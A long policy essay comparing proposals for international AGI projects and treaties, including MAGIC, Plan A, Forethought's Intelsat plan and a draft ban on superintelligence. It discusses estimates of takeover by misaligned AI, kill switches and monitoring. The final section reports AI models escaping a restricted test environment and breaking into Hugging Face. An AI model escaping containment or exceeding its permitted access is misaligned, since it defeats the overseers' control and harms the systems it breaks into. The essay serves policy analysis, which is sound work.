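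The three risks favor different designs for a joint project. Having few developers and tight security makes it easier to keep dangerous AI away from weak actors, but having few developers also makes it harder to prevent a concentration of power. Economists reserve the term "public good" for things that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce. Protection from a rogue AI fits that definition, but access to a frontier model does not, because its owner can cut off any user, so governments would have to choose to share access.

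A month before the essay, Bengio and 28 co-authors published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan for countries other than the United States and China. The paper calls these countries "bridge powers" if they have substantial AI talent and computing power but cannot stay at the frontier alone. The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. A bridge power that relies on foreign models risks losing access to them or having its data copied, and one that avoids them risks falling behind economically and militarily. The American order of June 2026, which cut off British users along with everyone else, was an early example of losing access.

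The partnership would have a few core facilities, rather than one in each member country, so that enough talented researchers worked in one place. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and receive licences to the resulting models. Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. They think the bridge powers could afford this together, and that better algorithms could make up for some of the difference in spending.

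They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the two superpowers. The figure includes people who left those countries long ago for American companies, so it is weak evidence of how many would return. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, think the gap is already too large to close. Under their alternative, reported in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 66* (2026), middle powers would align with one superpower and keep control of something that superpower needs.

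Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among the benefits for members. Bengio's 2023 rule forbade only dominance, so the two positions are technically compatible. But the purpose has changed from defending humanity against rogue AI to defending a group of countries against dependence. Other governments will probably find the new purpose less reassuring.

### Intelsat for AGI

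The most detailed plan for a monopoly is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. China, other countries and very large companies could join later by buying equity, but companies would not get votes.

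Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model outside the project unless the project approved the training and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved. It would contract out development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. It would favour helpful capabilities over dangerous ones and eventually build superintelligence. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The United States would have a majority of the votes, but major decisions would need wider consent, and the other founders would hold kill switches and parts of the encrypted weights.

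Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably stopped frontier training and did not attack members. They would share a tenth of the project's equity and get cheap but restricted access to models and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

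Forethought suggests that a few democracies should form a coalition before approaching the US, because they would have more bargaining power together. They could offer to share costs, supply researchers and give the project first claim on advanced chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or start a rival project. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and that whoever builds it first could disempower them.

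The costs are very uncertain. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the costs in Abecassis and colleagues' projection kept growing at the same rate, a leading run in 2030 would cost about $38 billion. An alliance of mid-sized economies might be able to pay $38 billion without the United States, but could hardly pay $1 trillion.

Forethought compares its coalition with three alternatives.

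| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Disadvantages of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Less risk of dictatorship; more legitimacy; more likely to share benefits; perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy, which could cause delay or dangerous mistakes; harder to keep secure |
| Private companies under regulation | Less racing; perhaps better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
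| A project led by the United Nations | Easier to achieve; fewer concessions to authoritarian governments; less exposed to Security Council deadlock | Weaker claim to legitimacy; China more likely to stay out, with a risk of a race or a conflict |

The larger lead is doubtful, at least in computing power. By Abecassis and colleagues' figures, countries other than the United States and China control a combined tenth or so of the world's supply. Even if they all joined, they would increase the American supply by only about an eighth. Allies could contribute more through chip-making equipment and skilled researchers. But most of the extra computing power for a single project would come from merging the efforts of American companies, which the US government could try to do without allies.

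The author tentatively considers the coalition the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual the arrangement would be. A footnoted version, Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, adds that these doubts have grown. The author now thinks it more likely that progress will speed up only modestly when AI systems improve their own software, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). Both developments would strengthen the case for leaving AGI to regulated companies. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* favours a version of this in which people and institutions around the world could buy shares in those companies. The Forethought author does not currently plan to continue the research.

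### Brundage's order of work

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, calls his proposal a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. He warns in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the name leaves most of the important choices open, including the project's goals and legal form, who joins and why, how members make decisions, and who may sell the results. The project could start from nothing or build on existing companies, and it could replace other frontier developers or work alongside them. Brundage wants a civilian project that gradually becomes the leading developer. The United States would be involved from the start, and he hopes every country eventually will be.

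Brundage's most useful addition is the order of the steps. The members would first build chips and data centres secure enough to prevent the theft of model weights. They would then work together on safety, for example by attacking one another's models to find flaws, and ask the public how much risk was acceptable. They would wait until after this work to pool their computing power and technical secrets and take AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute the benefits, mostly through controlled access and weaker versions of the models. Brundage argues that reckless outsiders would probably steal the results if members pooled capabilities first.

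He suggests starting small. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 per cent. Members could also sign contracts that took effect only after enough others had signed. This partly answers Henry Wallace's objection to the Baruch Plan, since nobody would have to take a large risk first. Gradual sharing works better for chips than for knowledge, because a company can withdraw its chips if a partner cheats but cannot take back a training method it has shared.

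### One project or several laboratories

Bengio, Brundage and Forethought all worry about concentrated power. Bengio would distribute the AI systems among several laboratories. Brundage would put the systems in one project but distribute the power to make decisions about them, and Forethought's plan is similar. Brundage points out that governments already impose duties on electricity monopolies, such as providing wide access. But a project with superintelligence, unlike an electricity company, might be able to overpower its regulator.

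There is a stronger case that a monopoly would reduce haste. Brundage argues that companies with similar capabilities cannot easily slow down, while a project far ahead of everyone else could take its time because outsiders could not catch up even if they ignored safety completely. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

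The effect on security is less clear. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examined whether Western efforts should merge into one project, probably with heavy US government involvement. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect, but not necessarily fewer components that an attacker could target, and it might provoke larger and earlier attacks. They tentatively guessed that centralising would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. Their article also came from Forethought, which has therefore published tentative conclusions on both sides. An international constitution might reduce the danger of concentrated power, but only if it could restrain the strongest member.

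If AI improves gradually, Bengio's laboratories could stay close to one another by sharing results. If one laboratory's system began to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few weeks might become too large for the others to close. The network would then become a monopoly without the voting rules and safeguards that Forethought wants agreed in advance. A single project could hire several companies to try different approaches, as its draft treaty allows. This would preserve variety in research, but it wouldn't give anyone an independent system to use if the project's leadership failed.

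### Whether democratic members make a project safer

Bengio gives two reasons to expect democracies to make safer decisions. Dictators face few checks, so they can act on a mistaken belief with too much confidence, and they tend to care more about keeping power than about risks to the public. He compares democratic decisions to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs several explanations of the evidence instead of relying on one. This comparison is not evidence about how democracies manage dangerous technology. Voters, courts and journalists can correct a government only when they know what it is doing, and much of the network's work would be secret. Even in a democracy, secrecy helped Groves's overestimate of the American atomic lead prevail, though Bush and Conant disagreed with it.

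Forethought has a better argument, which depends on the project having several democratic members. Each member would fear domination by the others and would insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want to become autocrats, so most of them are unlikely to want it at the same time. This favors a coalition over a national project, provided that the smaller members can restrain the largest. Trust in the United States is already a problem. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and policymakers at a 2026 meeting in Ottawa privately feared that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety.

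Membership could matter so much because the project might in effect become a world government, one of several possibilities considered in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). If the first AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project that built it might be able to disarm other countries and stop them from building their own, and its governing board would control the systems. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude in the number of people represented, while including all eight billion people adds at most two more.

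That is an odd way to measure representation, because it makes leaving out most of humanity look like a minor loss. The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a project. The survey is weak evidence about how governments would run a laboratory. In any case, Forethought chose the founders largely for their intelligence ties and their place in the chip industry, and did not include France or India.

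Democratic membership matters most for preventing the abuse of power. It does much less to prevent loss of control, since elected governments have no special technique for aligning a superintelligent system. It could still help if the members were more willing than a company or a dictator to stop when researchers warned them.

### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

A project that funds training runs ten times larger than anyone else's will look like an attempt to win the race to AGI. Forethought's author admits that it would bring AGI sooner but accepts this, arguing that time will be more useful later, when AI systems can do research and a project can put far more labour into safety than it can now. A project with a large lead could pause for several months at that point, but one with close rivals might not be able to.

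This reply assumes that the lead would last. Hadshar and Davidson point out that faster American development might reduce racing by widening the gap, or might cause China to speed up and cancel the advantage. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger. The reply also assumes that the project would use its lead to slow down. Intelsat for AGI would pay its members a return on their equity, so a long pause would cost the governments that voted on it money. Bengio's objection to for-profit laboratories applies too, even though most of the investors would be states.

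Bengio's ban on seeking dominance is meant to avoid this problem, but outsiders would struggle to believe it, because they would see secret, publicly funded laboratories building the strongest AI they could and working closely with the members' national-security agencies. Brundage's plan would at least put security and safety first. But he does not propose to stop companies from improving their models during those early steps, and he expects progress to accelerate once the members pool their resources, so a rival would have little reason to wait.

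Forethought responds to the fear of a race mainly with an offer to countries outside the project. To accept, China would have to give up its own frontier models in return for access that the project could later withdraw. The promise to respect China's sovereignty would be hardest to enforce after the project had built superintelligence, when China would need that promise most.

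## The case for a worldwide project that includes China

China has good reasons to refuse Forethought's offer. If it refused, the democracies' project would be racing against a country with its own chips, laboratories and army. Supporters of a worldwide project therefore want both leading powers to accept the same limits before either builds superintelligence.

### How much time a lead can buy

A coalition that is ahead can slow down only until its rival catches up. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of one worldwide plan, puts the American lead over China in model quality at about eight months. A coalition that used the whole lead for safety work would therefore have about eight months before it had to speed up again or let China pull ahead.

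Eight months is probably too short to get an AI that is smarter than its makers to share their values. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. In a July 2026 podcast interview, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up, he said this would probably take more than a year. He doubted that human researchers could do it in ten years without AI help.

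His group compared the main American strategies in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The table gives median guesses by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). The middle column shows the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over from humans.

| American strategy from 2029 | Time available | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
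|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| Domestic regulation and export controls | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| Sabotage of China's programme | 2 to 3 years | About 50% |
| Verified slowdown agreed with China | About 6 years | 72% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, and he favours the strategy in the last row, but the middle column does not depend much on his preferences. A country acting alone can use up its lead or try to widen it, while an agreement with the rival removes the need to finish before the rival catches up.

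Widening the lead by force could start a war. In the scenario's version of the sabotage strategy, other countries get no satisfactory answer when they ask how they can check what the American project is doing, and cyberattacks then escalate to physical attacks. Miles Brundage, whose own plan starts with shared security, warns that racing encourages developers to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or violent conflict, according to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

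An agreement between the United States and China would also address most of the problem. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, notes that American and Chinese companies are far ahead of everyone else in frontier AI. A treaty signed by a hundred other countries without them would leave the leading developers free to continue.

The claim that only a joint arrangement can slow development is too strong. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American development would slow China's too. American regulation could start a slowdown without China's consent, but it would become less effective as Chinese laboratories caught up and relied less on American ideas. A ten-year slowdown would almost certainly need China's agreement.

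### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would first impose a moratorium on all other training runs above a set amount of compute and require cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, to enforce it. Later, member states would keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

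The suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in Forethought's Intelsat plan, and it would fall as algorithms became more efficient. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a companion paper addressed to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, adds a lower "danger threshold". Between the two limits, companies could train a model only after giving regulators positive evidence that it was safe. Most AI, including medical imaging and fraud detection, would be below both limits.

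MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They would try to reproduce those abilities in systems whose workings they understood and whose limits they could prove. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable systems, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. MAGIC would first produce scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which it could share with every member at almost no cost, and would produce general-purpose AI later.

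The work would take place at one site, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison if they leaked secrets. Miotti adds a "kill switch", a system for detecting an emergency, alerting governments and quickly halting training or withdrawing a model. Officials would practise using it in regular drills.

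Every country could join the project, but only selected scientists would see the most advanced research. Hausenloy and colleagues think most governments would accept this in return for economic benefits and a safer world. They suggest that the United States and China could champion the project, but they do not address political feasibility or specify voting rules. Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the British summit, but they did not. His more recent campaign for a ban on superintelligence retains the prohibition but not the shared laboratory.

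### A constituent assembly

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, launched in December 2024, focuses mainly on how governments would write such a treaty. Its founder, the activist Rufo Guerreschi, expects ordinary treaty-making to fail, as he thinks it has on climate change and nuclear weapons. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) calls instead for a constituent assembly of governments, modelled on the convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787. The assembly would work intensively to a deadline. China, the United States and other powerful states would have more say in the drafting and receive a larger share of AI's benefits.

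Guerreschi argues against leaving the treaty to the United States and China, because nobody else could judge their progress until they published a text, and because other countries would refuse to obey very strict bans they had no part in writing.

The comparison with 1787 has an important weakness. The American constitution took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, so a few reluctant states could not block it. An AI treaty would fail at its main purpose if either the United States or China stayed out, so each has a veto whatever the voting weights. Guerreschi's later strategy reflects this. In a 2026 appeal for funding, Guerreschi writes that the outcome is "all in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and describes a campaign to win over people who influence Trump. The Coalition then had ten member organisations and had raised $60,000, which was enough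 to lobby for an assembly but not to convene one.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a year-by-year story in which the United States proposes a deal to China in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor's account, China accepts because it shares many American fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, inspectors check the declarations, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. Most other countries join by the end of the year, forming the Consortium.

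Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capabilities, which the United States and China raise together. The Consortium prefers progress from larger computers to progress from better algorithms, because governments can switch off data centres but can't recall a leaked algorithm. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the ceiling. For the next five years, closely monitored AI systems work on alignment in guarded data centres. A cautious move to superintelligence begins in 2040, although the pause could continue if alignment remained unsolved.

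Under Plan A, as Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it, existing companies do the training and each government regulates its own companies. The companies must publish their training methods, so dozens of firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. The plan has no shared laboratory but would put rival powers under one limit on development, which makes it closer to an arms-control agreement than to a joint project in the strict sense.

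Countries other than the two superpowers would get 45 per cent of the world's compute, but much less influence. Astral Codex Ten calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The benefits are unequal too. In the scenario's 2032, each American adult receives a $45,000 dividend from fees on compute and robots, while people elsewhere get an average of $1,200. The scenario presents this as a concession to political reality. Other governments may object to it, and MAGIC at least promises to share benefits equitably among its members.

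Five of the authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 3 to 15 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would still carry about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe.

### Mutual compute destruction

If Plan A's agreement collapsed, the result would be more dangerous than if there had been no agreement, because an intelligence explosion would then be much faster. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, each generation faster than the last. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion would therefore run about 25 times (5 × 5) faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. A process that would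 have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

"Dual-Use AI and the Case for an International, Peaceful and Democratic Development Project" proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its data centres against its rival there. If the deal broke down, each owner would destroy its machines to prevent their seizure, or the other side would attack them. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival. Both countries would keep a smaller reserve of compute, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal, so that losing the data centres would return them to their starting positions.

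Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but doubts that either government would carry out its threat to attack if the other cheated. In nuclear deterrence, a country doesn't attack because it expects retaliation. Under Plan A, a government that caught its rival cheating would have to attack first and then lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The attack might not stop the cheater from winning, because the cheater might already have copied its weights elsewhere. If the government hesitated for even a few days, the attack could come too late.

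Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, also argues that such exposed data centres could tempt a rival to seize them, or an owner to act rashly during a false alarm. He adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia merely as convenient locations. Early-warning radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no comparable signal for a dangerous training run, and experts might disagree about whether one had begun. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval once the stakes are high enough. This would remove the risk that people hesitate, but it would make false alarms much more dangerous.

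Forethought's better suggestion is for governments to stop building chip factories and data centres, and let software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, they could add hardware later, whereas few governments would agree to scrap thousands of valuable data centres. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, particularly if companies have to publish it.

### One secret site or many public ones

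Hausenloy and colleagues want secrecy because safety research can be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way for a small, well-understood model to match a large one, someone else could apply the method to the largest models and make them far more powerful. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A similarly argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on giant data centres useless. The commenter pointed out that Washington has restricted publication of military radar research since the Second World War.

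Plan A argues that companies should publish how they train their models, because no small group should be trusted to judge safety in private. Rivals and outside experts could then spot dangerous practices or a model secretly trained to serve its maker. National regulators could compare rules without handing their secrets to a world regulator. Companies would have less reason to rush out an improvement that competitors will copy, but they would also have less reason to pay for safety research, so governments would need to subsidise it.

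*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could use about 38 per cent of all progress in AI if all research were published, 24 per cent if only vetted auditors working in isolation saw it, and 7 per cent under nearly complete secrecy. The wider world would get 90, 40 and 0 per cent, respectively, of the information that matters for safety decisions. These are one author's guesses, but they show how much the proposal would give away to get outside scrutiny.

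The choice between publishing the methods and keeping them secret depends largely on how much compute dangerous AI needs. Publication does limited harm if dangerous AI needs huge data centres, because outsiders lack the chips, but it could be disastrous if a hidden cluster is enough. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the public ones, or comes close enough to force them to act, at about 20 per cent. But MAGIC's secrecy would mainly keep its methods from outsiders. If American and Chinese scientists discovered an efficient algorithm together, either government might learn of it and run it in secret at home.

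MAGIC also has a single point of failure. A thief would need to break into only one site, and a mistake in the project's safety reasoning might go unnoticed because no independent team could check it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a variant with fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own research, but acknowledge that it would be harder to secure. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, which later built on MAGIC, also proposes a small number of secure facilities.

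Spreading development among dozens of companies would guard against a seizure of power, as Bengio's network of laboratories would, but under both plans developers that share methods can make the same mistakes. A single careless company might also cause a disaster. A few laboratories open to inspectors from every member might be a better compromise than either original plan, provided that members could stop their own inspectors from taking methods home.

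### Concessions to an authoritarian government

Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in compute and give it the published algorithms. Forethought worries that if the deal then failed, China would be much more likely to win the race, which could produce a single global dictator. Destroying the new data centres would raise the American advantage in compute from about 2:1 back to 10:1, but China would keep what it had learned.

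Supporters of including China reply that excluding it does not protect the world from dictatorship. The AI Futures Project expects an unrestrained race to leave a tiny group, perhaps one company head or president, in control of the only superintelligent systems. Forethought agrees that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese domination. That judgement depends on how dangerous the race is, and Kokotajlo and his Plan A co-author Ryan Greenblatt disagree about this. If the leading American company slowed down briefly for safety, Kokotajlo would still put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 70 per cent, while Greenblatt would put it at about 20 per cent. The case for concessions to Beijing is much stronger if Kokotajlo's estimate is right.

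The plan also assumes that China knows it is losing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, and may not believe that a few months' delay in AI threatens its survival. One author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both governments must want the deal at the same time, and in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) saw them moving apart.

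A concession that both governments welcomed might harm their citizens. Plan A would give governments physical access to the traffic in AI data centres, and guarantee private use for only a small share of the world's compute. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that this would make it easy for governments to read almost anything people asked an AI. The author who replied said that surveillance would be worse under most other plans, and that Plan A could still work with much more private use. But mutual deterrence between the two superpowers can prevent a breach only if one of them objects to it, so it would not protect the privacy rules if both wanted to drop them.

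### Paralysis by veto

The scenario gives an example of how the Consortium would settle a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president telephones Xi, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should replace this kind of bargaining with rules, because a government would hesitate to expose its economy to a rival without knowing how the two would settle disputes. The scenario's author replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited critics to propose something better.

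Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the World War II alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact and neither side fully trusting the other. That alliance had a common enemy and a clear goal, and it broke down soon after victory, so it is a better model for starting cooperation than for sustaining it for ten years.

A veto is less dangerous if deadlock means that development stops. Under MAGIC, large training runs would be illegal by default and the laboratory would have to prove a system safe before going further, so disagreement would normally cause delay. In the 2031 dispute, however, the Chinese company could continue unless both governments agreed to stop it. Plan A would be safer if every new kind of training needed approval from both superpowers. The 1946 quarrel was instead about a veto on penalties, which Plan A avoids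 by letting each superpower act alone, at least while only two countries matter. If Europe reached the frontier and built some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy those.

If one country could block every increase in capabilities, the deadlock might keep the others safe for a while, but they may not tolerate it for long and might have a reason to leave. The AI Futures Project gives an international slowdown about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely survived two years.

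## The case for limits and inspection without a shared laboratory

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow limited weapons that each side designed and built on its own. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would likewise set international rules for AI without joint development. Some would forbid superintelligence until people know how to control it. Others would let companies keep building, and would have an international body either set standards for containing their models or rate governments on how well they regulate.

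### Forbidding superintelligence

In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti argues for a ban on the grounds that developers understand little about their own systems. He says engineers grow AI models from data instead of writing them line by line. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside the models. Miotti also argues that even if one scientist learned to control a superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from building one without that method. He quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, but he considers such cyberweapons a smaller danger than a system that nobody controls.

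Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home first and then negotiate an international agreement. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider that tried to build superintelligence. In September, after a summer of break-ins by AI models, Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). His June essay sets neither a technical limit nor a condition for ending the ban.

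A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, includes both limits and inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft restricts the steps that might lead to it.

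| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Illegal above 10²³ FLOP |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Legal only in a monitored facility |
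| Research towards superintelligence, or research that would undermine verification | Illegal |
| Running existing models; specialised AI such as self-driving cars | Legal |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP matches MAGIC's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much computation to train. Companies could therefore keep running models like it but could not train another from scratch.

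The limit on clusters does much to enforce the ceiling. Running at half its peak speed, the largest unmonitored cluster would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But it would pass 10²² in about two weeks, so a small firm could break the lower limit without anyone noticing.

Better algorithms would gradually make both limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring its training. A single invention can also produce roughly two years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no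 other way to keep a ban working.

They expect the research ban to affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, since few others have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. The list of approved techniques works like the "red light" of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. An inspector who finds an unlisted method in a monitored training run does not have to judge whether it is dangerous, because using it is already a violation. But the list doesn't help catch someone who develops a new method on a few chips at home. That is harder to detect and would depend on the interviews and informants.

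The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. Both would have to agree to any change, so a deadlock would leave the ban in place. The Council would also approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The draft seems to let either superpower block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services to fill such gaps.

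Scher and colleagues want nearly every other country to join too. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. Countries that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions first and, if those failed, efforts to disrupt their projects.

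### When the ban would end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of success, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. There would also have to be a cautious, "globally-monitored AI development project". Meeting these conditions might take decades.

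The draft therefore does not rule out a joint project for ever. It would put something close to one at the end of the process, whereas MAGIC would open its laboratory at the start. Scher and colleagues, like Miotti, object to starting with a laboratory because they think nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues accept the drawbacks mainly because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. A risk of that size would justify very burdensome precautions. But the estimate is about AI development in general, most of which is competitive. The case against a slow, closely inspected international laboratory depends on how dangerous that laboratory would be, and the estimate does not show that it would be as dangerous as a race.

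The nuclear precedent is also weaker than Miotti suggests. He points out that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty can still be a success if those countries never use them. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, a ban would have to prevent every attempt to build it.

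Leaving the chips in place adds to this danger. Scher and colleagues allow this so that people can keep using existing AI, but they admit that it would make a breakout much faster. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested a compromise, which two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, manufacturers would make only chips that can run existing models (inference) but can't train new ones. The public would keep its AI services, and new data centres would be of little use to a country that broke the agreement. Governments would still have to find the older chips, since Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they become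 a small share of the world's total.

One assumption in the draft no longer holds. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a ban had to come before anyone trained a model that was dangerous merely to run, because governments would otherwise have to police inference too, which is more invasive. The break-ins of 2026 were far from catastrophic, but the models responsible already exist, and the draft would allow their continued use.

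### An agency for containment and incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the test, AI agents had to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said in WTOP News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that people should take the attack as a warning not to make models smarter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replied in the same report that models able to attack can also help defenders, and that stories about dangerous AI help OpenAI raise money.

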